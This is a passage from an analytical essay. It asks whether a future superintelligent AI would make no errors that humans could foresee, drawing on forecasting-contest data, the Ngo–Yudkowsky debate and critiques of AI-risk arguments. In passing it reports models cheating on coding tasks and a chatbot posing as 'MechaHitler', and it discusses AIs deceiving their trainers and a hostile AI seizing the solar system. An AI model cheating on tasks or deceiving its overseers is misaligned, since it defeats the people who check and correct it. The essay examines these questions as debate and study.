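| 0.020 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| 0.032 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| 0.040 | 0 | 0 |

In the worked example, shown in the third row, the AI's squared error is 0.16 and the humans' is 0.192, so the AI is clearly the better forecaster. But the humans can still slightly improve its forecasts.

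The logarithmic scores used in the contest lead to the same conclusion. Suppose an efficient bot team forecasts 50% and the professionals forecast 60%. If 50% is the best estimate anyone can make from the evidence, the bots should lead by about 2 points on average. If the professionals forecast 70%, the bots should lead by nearly 9. If the bots are efficient, we can therefore calculate their expected lead from how much the teams disagree. The summer results could not exclude a lead of 2 points, but they would count strongly against a lead of 9.

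Individual results also suggest that the professionals could still add useful information to the bots' forecasts. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot in the summer, though such rankings depend partly on luck. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of the others by larger margins. The bots did better on questions with a numerical answer and worse on yes-or-no questions, so someone could propose using the bots for the first kind and the professionals for the second. That rule would have to improve on the bots' forecasts in a later season, because the spring results were used to devise it.

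Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) makes a different comparison. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and ForecastBench is a benchmark that scores them and AI systems on real events. A forum contributor in Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026) points out that the superforecasters made all their predictions in July 2024, while AI developers have kept entering new systems. Even if the two groups are now equally accurate, the table's first row applies to them, because equally accurate forecasters who disagree can improve on each other's forecasts.

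### Do human forecasts still help?

Some questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. The benchmark's organisers ran their own baseline models with and without a recent market price in the prompt, and scored them on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but Dominus calculates that they would have scored 70.9 by copying the price. So the models were not efficient relative to anyone who could ignore them and use the price. By the same calculation, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the price.

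Better systems pass that test, but a market price might still improve their forecasts. Alur and colleagues looked for the best mixture of their system's forecasts and market prices, with no negative weights. Market prices contain a great deal of human judgement, though they are not purely human forecasts because programs trade too.

| Questions | AI's squared error | Market's squared error | Best weight on the market (95% interval) | Mixture's squared error |
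|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.58) | 0.079 |
| 1,610 from busier markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) | 0.106 |

On the 1,610 questions, the mixture beat both the AI and the market, so neither was efficient relative to the other. The questions covered only 322 events, at five dates each, but the gain from adding the market price was still clear.

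The smaller test had too few questions, 76, to show whether the AI was efficient relative to the market. Adding the market price made the AI's forecasts slightly worse, as we would expect if it were efficient, but the interval for the weight on the market runs from zero to more than half. The AI had also apparently already seen the price in its prompt, which improved its score on these questions from 0.085 to 0.075. An AI that uses human forecasts well leaves people less to correct, so it can come closer to efficiency even if it would do worse without those forecasts.

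*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a contest to predict the success of new business ventures. Combining the best human's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a score of 0.67, lower than the model's score alone. Other simple averages and voting schemes also did worse than the model. This is evidence against simple averaging, but not against every use of human forecasts. An averaging rule can fail because the humans have nothing to add or because it gives them too much weight. In the worked example, giving the humans half the weight would raise the squared error by 0.006, but giving them a tenth would reduce it.

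Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, reversed the test by asking whether language models could improve on existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods. They used 4,974 questions whose outcomes were known, and calculated the weights for combining forecasts only from questions resolved earlier. The best of their four models had a squared error about 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts. Even so, a combination that included the models had an error 3.35% lower than that of the existing forecasts alone (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The existing forecasts were therefore much better than the models but not efficient relative to them. An AI could likewise be much better than human professionals without being efficient relative to them.

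The models had no access to news, so they weren't simply contributing new facts, although some might have learned hints about the outcomes in training. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to those of a stronger one can add more than a strong one that makes the same errors. This also explains why the models helped less when many people had already contributed. Tiwari and colleagues found that the models' total weight averaged 0.20 on the quarter of questions with the least trading or the smallest crowds, and only 0.03 on the quarter with the most. Busy markets were closer to efficient relative to these models, though Tiwari and colleagues warn that participation may not be the cause.

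Their results also show how much sample size matters. On the main set, the combination lowered the squared error by 0.00254, a clearly significant improvement. On a separate set of 1,173 questions, the reduction was 0.00227, but its 95% interval included zero. A reader who saw only the second result might conclude that the models did not improve accuracy.

### Where the tests run out

All these tests concern particular people and systems. A test against ten professionals cannot establish efficiency relative to all humans, because someone who didn't take part might have spotted errors that the ten missed. It also can't directly test an AI that nobody has built. Researchers can measure how the weight that human forecasts deserve changes as AI systems improve. It would be evidence for the efficiency premise if that weight kept falling towards zero in one domain after another, and evidence against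 it if the weight stayed at 0.1 while the systems became far more accurate than people. Either way, someone would still have to argue that the trend would continue in much more capable systems.

Some domains offer too few trials to test a claim of efficiency. Forecasting contests partly solve this problem by pooling one-off events, such as particular elections or product launches. But the pooled results support a conclusion about an unusual event only if forecasters make similar kinds of errors about that event and the pooled ones. An AI could be efficient on thousands of questions about elections and interest rates and still make a predictable mistake about a war between nuclear powers. Long-range forecasts can also take decades to test.

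Actions in a unique crisis are even harder to test. If a government overrides an AI's advice, nobody finds out what would have happened had the government followed it. In chess, testers can solve this problem with a coin toss because they can compare thousands of positions, but a crisis that happens once has no comparison group. An attempt by humanity to stop a hostile superintelligence would be such a crisis.

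## Whether the theory has made predictions in advance

Nobody can run such tests on a superintelligence, so people who make claims about one have to rely on a theory of how very capable agents behave. Yudkowsky relies heavily on expected utility theory. If that theory had correctly predicted things that people didn't already know, that would be a reason to trust it about machines that nobody has built. In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky argued over whether it had made such predictions, in a long written conversation that they later published.

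In expected utility theory, an agent gives every possible outcome *o* a score *U*(*o*). It rates each action *a* by averaging the scores of the outcomes that might follow, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the action with the highest average:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Instrumental efficiency uses the same kind of average but is a separate claim. An agent could follow this formula with badly wrong probabilities, and a human could then foresee its mistakes.

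Ngo was wary partly because an earlier theory had misled Yudkowsky. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had argued that AI could advance very quickly by improving its own design. AI then advanced quickly without doing so, largely because researchers trained bigger networks with more computing power. Yudkowsky admitted to Ngo that he should have foreseen this possibility, but he thought his argument was still correct and applied to a later stage of AI development. Ngo replied that anyone who forecasts events from such an argument also assumes that nothing else will make the argument less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said people should learn to state such assumptions out loud.

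### "People want stuff"

Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence. He thought brains that evolved for life on the savanna got people to the Moon because a simple structure underlies goal-directed thinking, and simple structures carry over to new problems.

Ngo said he was asking for successful predictions. Yudkowsky answered that there weren't many, because people already knew most of what the theory implies. He compared the theory with evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy sex. A sceptic can dismiss this as common sense, but Yudkowsky argued that if evolution hadn't shaped minds, creatures might just as easily have loved rolling down hills.

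When Ngo pressed him, he replied, "People want stuff. They want some things more than others." He said they also think some events are more likely than others, and act on both kinds of judgement. He added that if a regulation stops someone from making money one way, the theory implies that they will look for another. He called these predictions, though not advance predictions.

Ngo objected that people can make almost any theory fit what they have already seen. Yudkowsky replied that they can do so only by reasoning badly, since correctly applied theories differ in how well they account for the past. Ngo thought the dispute was about whether Yudkowsky had applied his own theory correctly. He noted that people cleverer than either of them had badly misjudged how well a theory fitted old data.

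Yudkowsky is right about the logic, since Bayes' rule gives old evidence the same weight as new. Astronomers had known about the oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades, but it was still strong evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity, because his equations gave the right figure with no room for adjustment. "People want stuff" is much weaker evidence for expected utility theory, because someone who thinks people act on habit and rules of thumb would also expect them to want some things more than others.

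Ngo worries about people who do have room to adjust their answers. Someone who reasons loosely can conclude that a theory implied whatever happened. Predicting in advance prevents this, because they have to commit to an answer before they know the outcome.

Yudkowsky also argued that we have only two major data points on general intelligence, natural selection and human beings. He said we can either reason carefully about those two or profess modesty while relying on unstated theories. Ngo, by contrast, thought that having so few data points made it a serious omission that nobody had used the theory to predict something new about either of them.

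He named probability theory as a fundamental theory that had passed this test, mostly through applications of the central limit theorem, which implies that the sum of many small independent influences follows a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that by that standard he could count every useful algorithm built on expected utility, including the rules for when to stop searching and accept an offer. He rightly thought this would be cheating, because an algorithm that helps someone choose a flat is evidence that the mathematics is useful, but not that minds work that way.

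Yudkowsky said that his confidence already allowed for the missing predictions. If he were lost in a forest without a map, he would guess which way was north and set off, but less confidently than if he had one. Yet he still expressed a lot of confidence for someone without those predictions. Earlier in the same conversation, he put the chance that an unforeseen "miracle" would save humanity at less than 10%, though he said this was largely because people were so unprepared to take advantage of one.

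### Where the exact theory fails

Expected utility theory does rule out some behaviour when it is stated exactly. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that have been a problem for the theory ever since. In the first, you choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, you choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million.

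Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. Write *U*₀, *U*₁ and *U*₅ for the scores that someone gives to nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring the certain million means that

$$U_1 > 0.89\,U_1 + 0.10\,U_5 + 0.01\,U_0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 0.11\,U_1 > 0.10\,U_5 + 0.01\,U_0$$

Preferring the 10% chance of $5 million means that

$$0.10\,U_5 + 0.90\,U_0 > 0.11\,U_1 + 0.89\,U_0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 0.10\,U_5 + 0.01\,U_0 > 0.11\,U_1$$

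These contradict each other, so no set of scores can explain both choices. One of Yudkowsky's two data points therefore departs from the theory in a way psychologists can reliably predict.

He had allowed for this by telling Ngo that minds combine desires and probabilities "roughly" as the theory describes. The rough version is consistent with Allais's choices, but it rules out less. A defender could add that people break the rules because their intelligence is limited, and that a more capable AI would break them less often. That may be true, but the evidence would have to come from AI systems, because people going to the Moon doesn't show how a more capable AI would behave.

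### A test in bacteria

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, took up Ngo's challenge in the comments on the conversation. His example was the chemistry that keeps a bacterium alive. A bacterium can often turn chemical A into B and B into A, because its surroundings may be rich in either. Running both reactions at once would waste energy, so anyone would expect the cell to suppress one.

Wentworth generalised this to any number of chemicals. He predicted that at any given time, biologists should be able to assign a value to every chemical, including those that carry energy, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its products. If *v* is the value, then every reaction that the cell keeps running must satisfy

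$$\sum_{\text{inputs}} v \;\le\; \sum_{\text{products}} v$$

Suppose that turning A into B uses up one unit of an energy carrier E, and that turning B back into A neither uses nor yields any. If both reactions run at once, then *v*(A) + *v*(E) ≤ *v*(B) and *v*(B) ≤ *v*(A). Together these imply *v*(E) ≤ 0, so energy would be worthless to the cell. Researchers could measure which reactions are running in a real bacterium and have a computer search for values that satisfy all the inequalities with *v*(E) > 0. If no such values existed, the prediction would have failed.

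Wentworth had seen no data on the question, so he made this prediction in advance. He expected many exceptions in cell signalling networks, where burning energy can help a cell respond quickly, but few in metabolism. He also sketched a harder test involving stored resources such as fat. The value of a store should be a weighted average of its values in the environments the organism might meet, with weights that are consistent across resources.

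He then added that if the prediction failed, biologists would probably have discovered something interesting, such as a use for the energy that nobody had understood. Another commenter thought this meant no result could count against the theory. Wentworth replied that this second claim was also a falsifiable prediction. Biologists could examine the apparent waste, and if they found no hidden use, that would count heavily against the theory. The commenter agreed that this was a good way to think about such failures.

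Le Verrier's unseen planets were testable in the same way, since astronomers could look for them. But Wentworth did not say how long biologists should search for a hidden use before concluding that there is none, and without a limit the theory would have its escape clause again.

His fallback closely resembles the claim of instrumental efficiency. When a biologist thinks the bacterium is making a mistake, the theory implies that the biologist has probably missed something. Biologists can study thousands of reactions, so they could count how often this is true. But even an excellent record would be weak evidence about AI. Evolution has had billions of years to remove waste from bacterial metabolism, while developers train an AI for months and then give it tasks it has never seen.

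Commenters disagreed about who has to argue that the theory carries over to AI. The one who had objected to the escape clause thought that anyone who applies an abstraction in a new domain should justify doing so. Another, dxu, thought that critics should identify a particular difference between AI and the cases where the theory works, and show that it undermines the conclusion. Defenders have more to justify, since they are asking for near-certainty. A critic who has found no flaw can still reasonably doubt a theory that hasn't been tested on anything similar to AI.

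### "Functionally unfalsifiable"

Barnett and colleagues make a similar complaint about the theory that AIs will have alien motives. They argue that a theory of what training does to AIs should make testable predictions about existing AIs, and that if it makes them only about future superintelligences, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence.

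That theory is independent of the efficiency premise, since an AI could be efficient and kind, or hostile and prone to blunders that a child could foresee. But the premise also has trouble meeting the same standard. The discovery that amateurs can trap KataGo refuted a claim about KataGo, but the premise is about some future AI, so it is compatible with any number of flaws in existing programs. To meet the standard, a defender would have to add a claim about how errors that people can foresee should change as systems improve.

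Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky and Soares explain away friendly behaviour. The essay quotes the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's claim to be friendly reveals little about its motives, because developers trained it until it made such claims. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be equally suspicious of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

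The comparison is unfair to the supplement. Most people know from long experience that coworkers rarely poison anyone, and nobody trained the coworker to seem harmless. A job interview is a better comparison. Suppose an AI with good motives would behave well in 99% of ordinary conversations, and one with bad motives in 95%. Seeing an AI behave well in one conversation then multiplies the odds that its motives are good by only about 1.04. A million such conversations are not a million independent tests, since whatever makes the AI behave well in one probably makes it behave well in the others.

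But an AI's friendliness is not evidence of bad motives, even if it is only weak evidence of good ones, so anyone who expects alien motives needs other grounds. The essay's better evidence is that people often put AIs in situations that never appeared in training, and give them new tools and powers, yet rarely catch them plotting. S.K., a LessWrong contributor who reposted the essay with comments between its paragraphs, replied that no known model could survive without people or take over, so a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, both sides should expect AIs not to plot, and neither can use the absence of plots as evidence.

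The supplement does cite six kinds of bad behaviour by existing models as evidence. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases are just what you would expect if AIs had alien drives, and that they contradict the idea that making AIs nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also cheat, blackmail and admire Hitler, so the list fits human drives better than alien ones.

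S.K. thought the cases were stranger than that. Grok's instructions were only not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate, and almost no human would respond to them by posing as Hitler. S.K. also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o became obsessed with spirals, which is hard to trace to any human desire.

The six cases count against the view that it is easy to make AIs nice. They barely help to decide whether AIs' drives are alien or human, because neither side said beforehand which behaviours would distinguish the two. They also aren't advance predictions, since Yudkowsky and Soares compiled the list after the events. If cases like these support their theory, periods without them must count against it, at least a little. Suppose the theory gives a 90% chance of such an incident in a year and a rival theory gives 60%. An incident would then multiply the odds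 in the theory's favour by 1.5, and a year without one would divide them by 4.

Barnett and colleagues propose a rival theory, in which training shapes behaviour closely and predictably. They argue that evolution can affect a brain only through genes, whereas the usual training method for AI adjusts every connection in the network directly, much as learning does in a person. Their example is that someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K. objected that people brought up to disapprove of extramarital sex often have it anyway. The lending example is open to the same objection, because medieval merchants knew that the Church forbade usury and became expert at disguising interest as something else. Yudkowsky told Ngo that people who want money respond to regulations in this way.

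In the essay, Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares's whole method resembles theology, and they don't just mean that it is wrong. They think belief in a flat Earth is false but not theological, because it starts from observations. Yudkowsky and Soares, they say, instead reason at length about idealised beings of enormous power, explain their concepts through parables, and conclude that humanity must either succeed completely or die.

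Idealised objects are common in science, though. Physicists use an imaginary heat engine, the Carnot engine, to calculate the greatest efficiency any real engine could have. It is useful because engineers can measure real engines against it. The efficient agent is a respectable idealisation for the same reason, as long as people compare its forecasts and choices with those of real systems, a comparison that parables can't provide.

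Some readers rejected the demand for observations. One, commenting on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the case for AI risk has to rest on logic because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive the people training it, a superhuman AI could presumably think of one too. The reader also complained that when researchers demonstrate bad behaviour, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial.

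That complaint is fair, because critics can explain away evidence too. Still, a logical argument can only give its conclusion the support that its premises already have. It almost follows from the meaning of "superhuman" that such an AI could think of a deception. But the claim that it would want to deceive anyone is about what training produces, so logic alone can't establish it.

### A refutation that failed

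In November 2021 Yudkowsky made a risky claim against Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects AI to improve fairly smoothly, and lost. This is a counterexample to the assumption that defenders avoid risky claims, on which the charge of unfalsifiability rests. In September the two had already debated how smoothly AI would improve, starting from an essay in which Christiano placed the main disagreement in the period before superintelligence exists. People can check claims about that period while it lasts.

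The dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky in November was about EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, whereas DeepMind's MuZero had used at least 200 million. Yudkowsky wrote that this result, if true, seemed to falsify Christiano's view as applied to modern AI.

Christiano replied that MuZero's designers had probably not been trying to learn from so little play, and that he would need to know how fast others had been improving on the same task. Auxiliary assumptions like these can save any theory, but people could check these ones, and they held up. One outside estimate was that the older method would have needed only about four times as much play. Christiano estimated that progress had been roughly fourfold, twofold and fourfold in successive years. DeepMind soon published similar results, and its paper barely mentioned the measure that had impressed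 Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky conceded that Christiano had won a "Bayes point", meaning that the outcome favoured Christiano's theory. He added that most weeks will be uneventful even if progress comes in jumps, so Christiano should win a little in most weeks and Yudkowsky should win a larger amount every year or two.

This claim is testable if both sides give probabilities. Suppose Yudkowsky gives a 2% chance of a big jump in any week, and Christiano gives 0.5%. A jump multiplies the odds in Yudkowsky's favour by 4. A quiet week multiplies them by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985, so it takes about 91 quiet weeks to cancel one jump. If jumps came every year, the odds would move steadily in Yudkowsky's favour, and if none came for five years they would be heavily against him.

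Neither man supplied such numbers. Christiano offered to bet on almost any event in AI, and expected to do better than Yudkowsky in practically any category. Yudkowsky found it hard to name an event on which they clearly differed, and said that in his view most of the future is unpredictable. His position is consistent, but it means that ordinary events will rarely provide evidence for his theory.

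### The record

Defenders have nevertheless made some predictions. The table shows how each one stood as of December 2026 and what its failure would have been evidence against.

| Prediction | Date | Outcome | What failure would count against |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis | 2007 | Came true in November 2026 | Little, because the claim had no deadline |
| Humanlike online companions may appear before AI kills everyone | 2021 | Came true | Almost nothing |
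| AI kills everyone before self-driving cars are commercialised | 2021, softened that November | False | A forecast of timing |
| No long period of economically powerful but limited AI | 2021 | Undecided | A forecast of how fast AI becomes dangerous |
| No AI makes two strawberries with identical cells unless the world ends | 2021 | Untested | A theory of which abilities are dangerous |

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved it. They released the proof as about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that specialise in computer-checked mathematics endorsed it the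 next day.

Anyone who said that machines would never prove the Riemann hypothesis was wrong. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* suggests that "shock" may be a better word for the proof than "achievement", so the claim that an AI can prove the hypothesis was bolder than "people want stuff". But if the hypothesis had still been open in 2026, a defender could have kept making that claim.

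The proof is evidence of great ability, which is not the same as efficiency. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge directed the search, which began in a simpler setting, and Claude made a key suggestion near the end. So a human may have improved on the model's choices along the way.

Writers on AI risk had a darker story about the same problem. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a thought experiment, possibly due to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which someone asks an AI to prove the hypothesis and it turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. That didn't happen, but it would be unfair to call the story a failed prediction, because it concerns an AI powerful enough to seize the solar system. The actual outcome does show that an AI can help solve a famously hard problem long before it has such power.

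Yudkowsky mentioned companions when Ngo asked him what impressive technology might reach the market before the end. He said he wouldn't be surprised by online anime companions that held humanlike conversations, because small developers could release them without help from big companies or approval from regulators. Millions of people now use AI companions, and in 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released an anime one. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for naming the product so exactly. But he gave no probability, and he would not have been wrong if companions had never appeared.

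The forecast about self-driving cars was much riskier. Yudkowsky first told Ngo that he expected AGI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people.) Before the transcript came out, he added a comment saying that he had put this incautiously and might better have said he "would very tentatively guess" it. Even the softened forecast was wrong, because Waymo was already selling driverless rides in part of Phoenix at the time, and by 2025 it was selling over 200,000 a week across several American cities.

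His reasoning shows why this is hardly any evidence against the efficiency premise. He thought anyone who could build AGI could also build a self-driving car, but that getting the car approved and onto the roads would take longer than the world had left. He was wrong about how soon AGI would arrive, how slowly regulators would act, or both, but an AI could still be efficient even if it arrived ten years late.

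The prediction about limited AI affects what people can expect to see before AI becomes dangerous. Ngo hoped for a period, perhaps a decade, in which AI would transform the economy without being dangerous. Yudkowsky's theory mostly ruled that out, though he said he wasn't confident. He later commented that he thought he had understated his confidence, and that he would be very pleasantly surprised by five years in which people used AI to raise world output dramatically.

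AI is now in wide use, but world output has not clearly broken from its earlier trend, so it is hard to say whether the five years have begun. Yudkowsky also told Ngo that if such a period came, he would have no right to "yell at reality", since some valuable tasks might turn out not to need general intelligence. A long and prosperous period would therefore make his theory less likely without refuting it. It would be compatible with the efficiency premise, because an AI built at the end of the period could still be efficient.

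His clearest prediction about what won't happen involves strawberries. He doubted that anyone could get an AI to build something that makes two strawberries identical down to the cells, and puts them on a plate, without the world ending. He chose the task because it seems to require inventing a whole field of engineering without detailed simulations that take little computing power. If an AI did this and the world survived, he would be wrong about how dangerous such an AI must be. But that result wouldn't test the assumption of efficiency, because the AI might have made many foreseeable errors along the way.

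None of the five predictions is about the errors AI systems make, so the table can't show whether the efficiency premise is true. Yudkowsky's 2016 judgement of AlphaGo's strange moves was about such errors, and he had to correct it within days.

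## Whether the uneven abilities of real AI systems undercut the premise

Existing AI systems make many errors that people can foresee, even though they outperform experts at other tasks. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged". According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the term comes from an experiment in which 758 consultants used a language model. They did much better on tasks the model could handle, and worse on a similarly difficult task that it couldn't do.

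Today's AI systems are uneven, but this alone doesn't contradict a premise about some future AI. To undercut the premise, a critic has to argue that AI systems will stay uneven however capable they become, and that their weaknesses will include some in the domains that matter for risk, because the premise covers only those domains. If future AIs were superb at hacking, persuasion and strategy but bad at arranging flowers, they would be uneven and the premise could still be true. It would be false if people could always foresee some of an AI's errors in a domain that matters for risk.

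An AI's abilities could also be uneven without leaving people any advantage. If it were vastly better than us at mathematics and only slightly better at persuasion, we might still be unable to correct it in either.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at tasks that seem obvious to people. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and any way of weighting them is arbitrary, so similarly plausible scoring methods will give the same system very different scores. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes in the same domain.

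Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's work on "savant" systems, which far exceed humans at some tasks and fall far short at others. Schneider counts today's chatbots among them, and warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent may be surprised. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that an AI will ever outperform people at virtually all intellectual tasks. They argue that machines work differently from brains, and that as long as this is true, people will probably keep some advantages.

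The lack of a single scale is no threat to the efficiency premise. Let *aᵢ* be the AI's score in domain *i*, *hᵢ* the best human score, and *wᵢ* the weight that someone gives to the domain. Then

$$a_i \ge h_i \ \text{ for every } i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_i w_i a_i \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i h_i \ \text{ for all weights } w_i \ge 0$$

If an AI is at least as good as people in every domain, it ranks at least as high overall, however the domains are weighted. The choice of weights can reverse the ranking only when the AI is better in some domains and people are better in others. A defender of the premise can therefore compare an AI with people one domain at a time, without having to say how intelligent it is overall.

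The argument about architecture is a bigger threat to the premise, but a different design doesn't guarantee that people will keep an advantage. A pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, and there is no kind of multiplication that people do more reliably. But in Go, people found a way to trap a program that outplayed every professional. According to a comment on the Arbital page about efficiency, an AI that isn't efficient at chess can't be playing superhuman chess. The Go program shows that this reasoning fails for at least one game.

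Chilson and Schwitzgebel also hold that bizarre errors, on their own, don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, so it would be rash to dismiss an AI as harmless because it mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle. Researchers can alter a photograph so subtly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) gets it wrong. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, which counts against some critics' conclusion that classifiers understand nothing. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody thinks these disprove human intelligence.

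This warning doesn't protect the efficiency premise, because efficiency is a stricter standard than outstanding intelligence. A system falls short of it by making even one kind of error that people can reliably correct. If the most capable systems will always fail at some obvious tasks, great ability doesn't make them efficient, at least on those tasks.

Such failures can count against efficiency even if people can't predict them, because the definition of efficiency includes the AI's answer in what the observer knows. Someone who sees a picture of a strawberry labelled "toy poodle" knows at once that the label is wrong, even if nobody could have guessed beforehand which picture would fool the program. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) emphasises that the errors of generative AI are often local and opaque, so users find it hard to tell where a system is reliable. A defender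 might cite this unpredictability, but opaque errors are compatible with efficiency only if people can't recognise them once they have seen the answer.

### Mr. Humman's arrows

Yudkowsky's November 2025 short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* makes fun of people who think that one side can't be better if the two have different strengths. Mr. Humman is a small-town chess player who believes that all "top-tier" players, including himself, are stronger in some places and weaker in others. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master, loses without noticing how badly, and then offers to team up to cover the master's weaknesses.

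A young woman called Tessa explains Humman's mistake. She asks him to imagine an arrow for every possible chess position, showing whether he or the town's best player would probably make the better move, and by how much. The arrows don't all point the same way, but 90% of them point towards the town's best player, so Humman is the worse player even though he is right that chess skill is complicated.

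Tessa points out that if intelligence having many dimensions meant that nothing could be smarter than a human, it would also mean that humans are no smarter than squirrels. This is a good reply to anyone who makes that inference, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't, since they accept that an AI could be extremely proficient across a wide range of tasks.

The arrows also show how far superiority is from efficiency. If 90% of them favour the champion, Humman has the better move in up to 10% of positions. He can't use this advantage unless he knows which positions they are. Suppose that he overrules the champion whenever he feels sure. Let *q* be the share of those cases in which his move is better, *g* the average gain when it is, and *l* the average loss when it isn't. Overruling the champion helps only if

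$$q\,g > (1-q)\,l$$

When gains and losses are the same size, Humman must be right more than half the time to come out ahead. If his confidence is worthless, he will be right about 10% of the time and do a lot of harm. But if he is right 60% of the time in one type of endgame, the champion isn't efficient relative to him. Tessa similarly points out that other masters might see weaknesses in the master that Humman can't.

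The picture can be extended from chess to tasks in general. Suppose that an AI's advantage over the best humans varies from task to task along a bell curve, with average μ and standard deviation σ. The share of tasks on which people are still better depends only on the ratio of the two:

| Average advantage ÷ spread (μ/σ) | Share of tasks on which people are better | Number of such tasks in 10,000 |
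|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 230 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 13 |
| 4 | 0.003% | fewer than 1 |

Human advantages will almost disappear if AI keeps improving on average and the spread of its abilities stays the same, but if the spread grows as fast as the average, the share of human advantages won't change, however capable the AI becomes. Real abilities may not follow a bell curve, and deep weaknesses like the one in Go, though rare, could be more common than the table implies.

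Some readers disliked the story. One found Humman so unlikeable that he read like a straw man. Another replied that people at Google DeepMind do use one of Humman's arguments, which is based on comparative advantage, the economic principle that a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is more productive at everything. Humman thinks this proves that the master would play better with his help. Tessa answers that the master would need longer to explain a position to Humman than to solve it. Likewise, an AI might have flaws that people could correct in principle, but it might act too fast for them to do so.

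### Do abilities rise together?

If AI abilities rose together, a system that greatly surpassed people at some tasks might be expected to surpass them at the rest. Researchers have looked for this pattern by comparing AI models' scores on the same tests. The research group Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in exactly the same order on both. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

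Researchers also calculate how much of the variation in scores a single number per model could explain. On human cognitive tests, a single number per person could typically explain 40–60%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 AI models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that found 65.6%.

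Part of this agreement is due to steady improvement over time, since models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI points out. When Krakauer removed that improvement, the share fell from 90% to 77%. There were also hints that newer models are specialising. On four benchmarks, one number explained 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released since September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived.

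Krakauer cautions that four models are too few to confirm a change. Correlations could also weaken without anyone having specialised, because a benchmark can't separate the best models when they all score near the maximum. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found the top five coding models within 1.3 percentage points of one another on a standard programming benchmark, and argues that new differences appear elsewhere as scores on old benchmarks approach the maximum.

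Even a perfect correlation would not show that AI is becoming efficient, as these invented scores illustrate:

| | Mathematics | Spatial puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 10 |
| Model B | 75 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 30 |
| Human experts | 50 | 95 |

The three models' scores on the different tests are perfectly correlated, so one number is enough to describe how the models differ. Yet each model beats the experts at mathematics and does far worse than they do at puzzles. The correlation studies compare models only with each other, not with people as the premise does.

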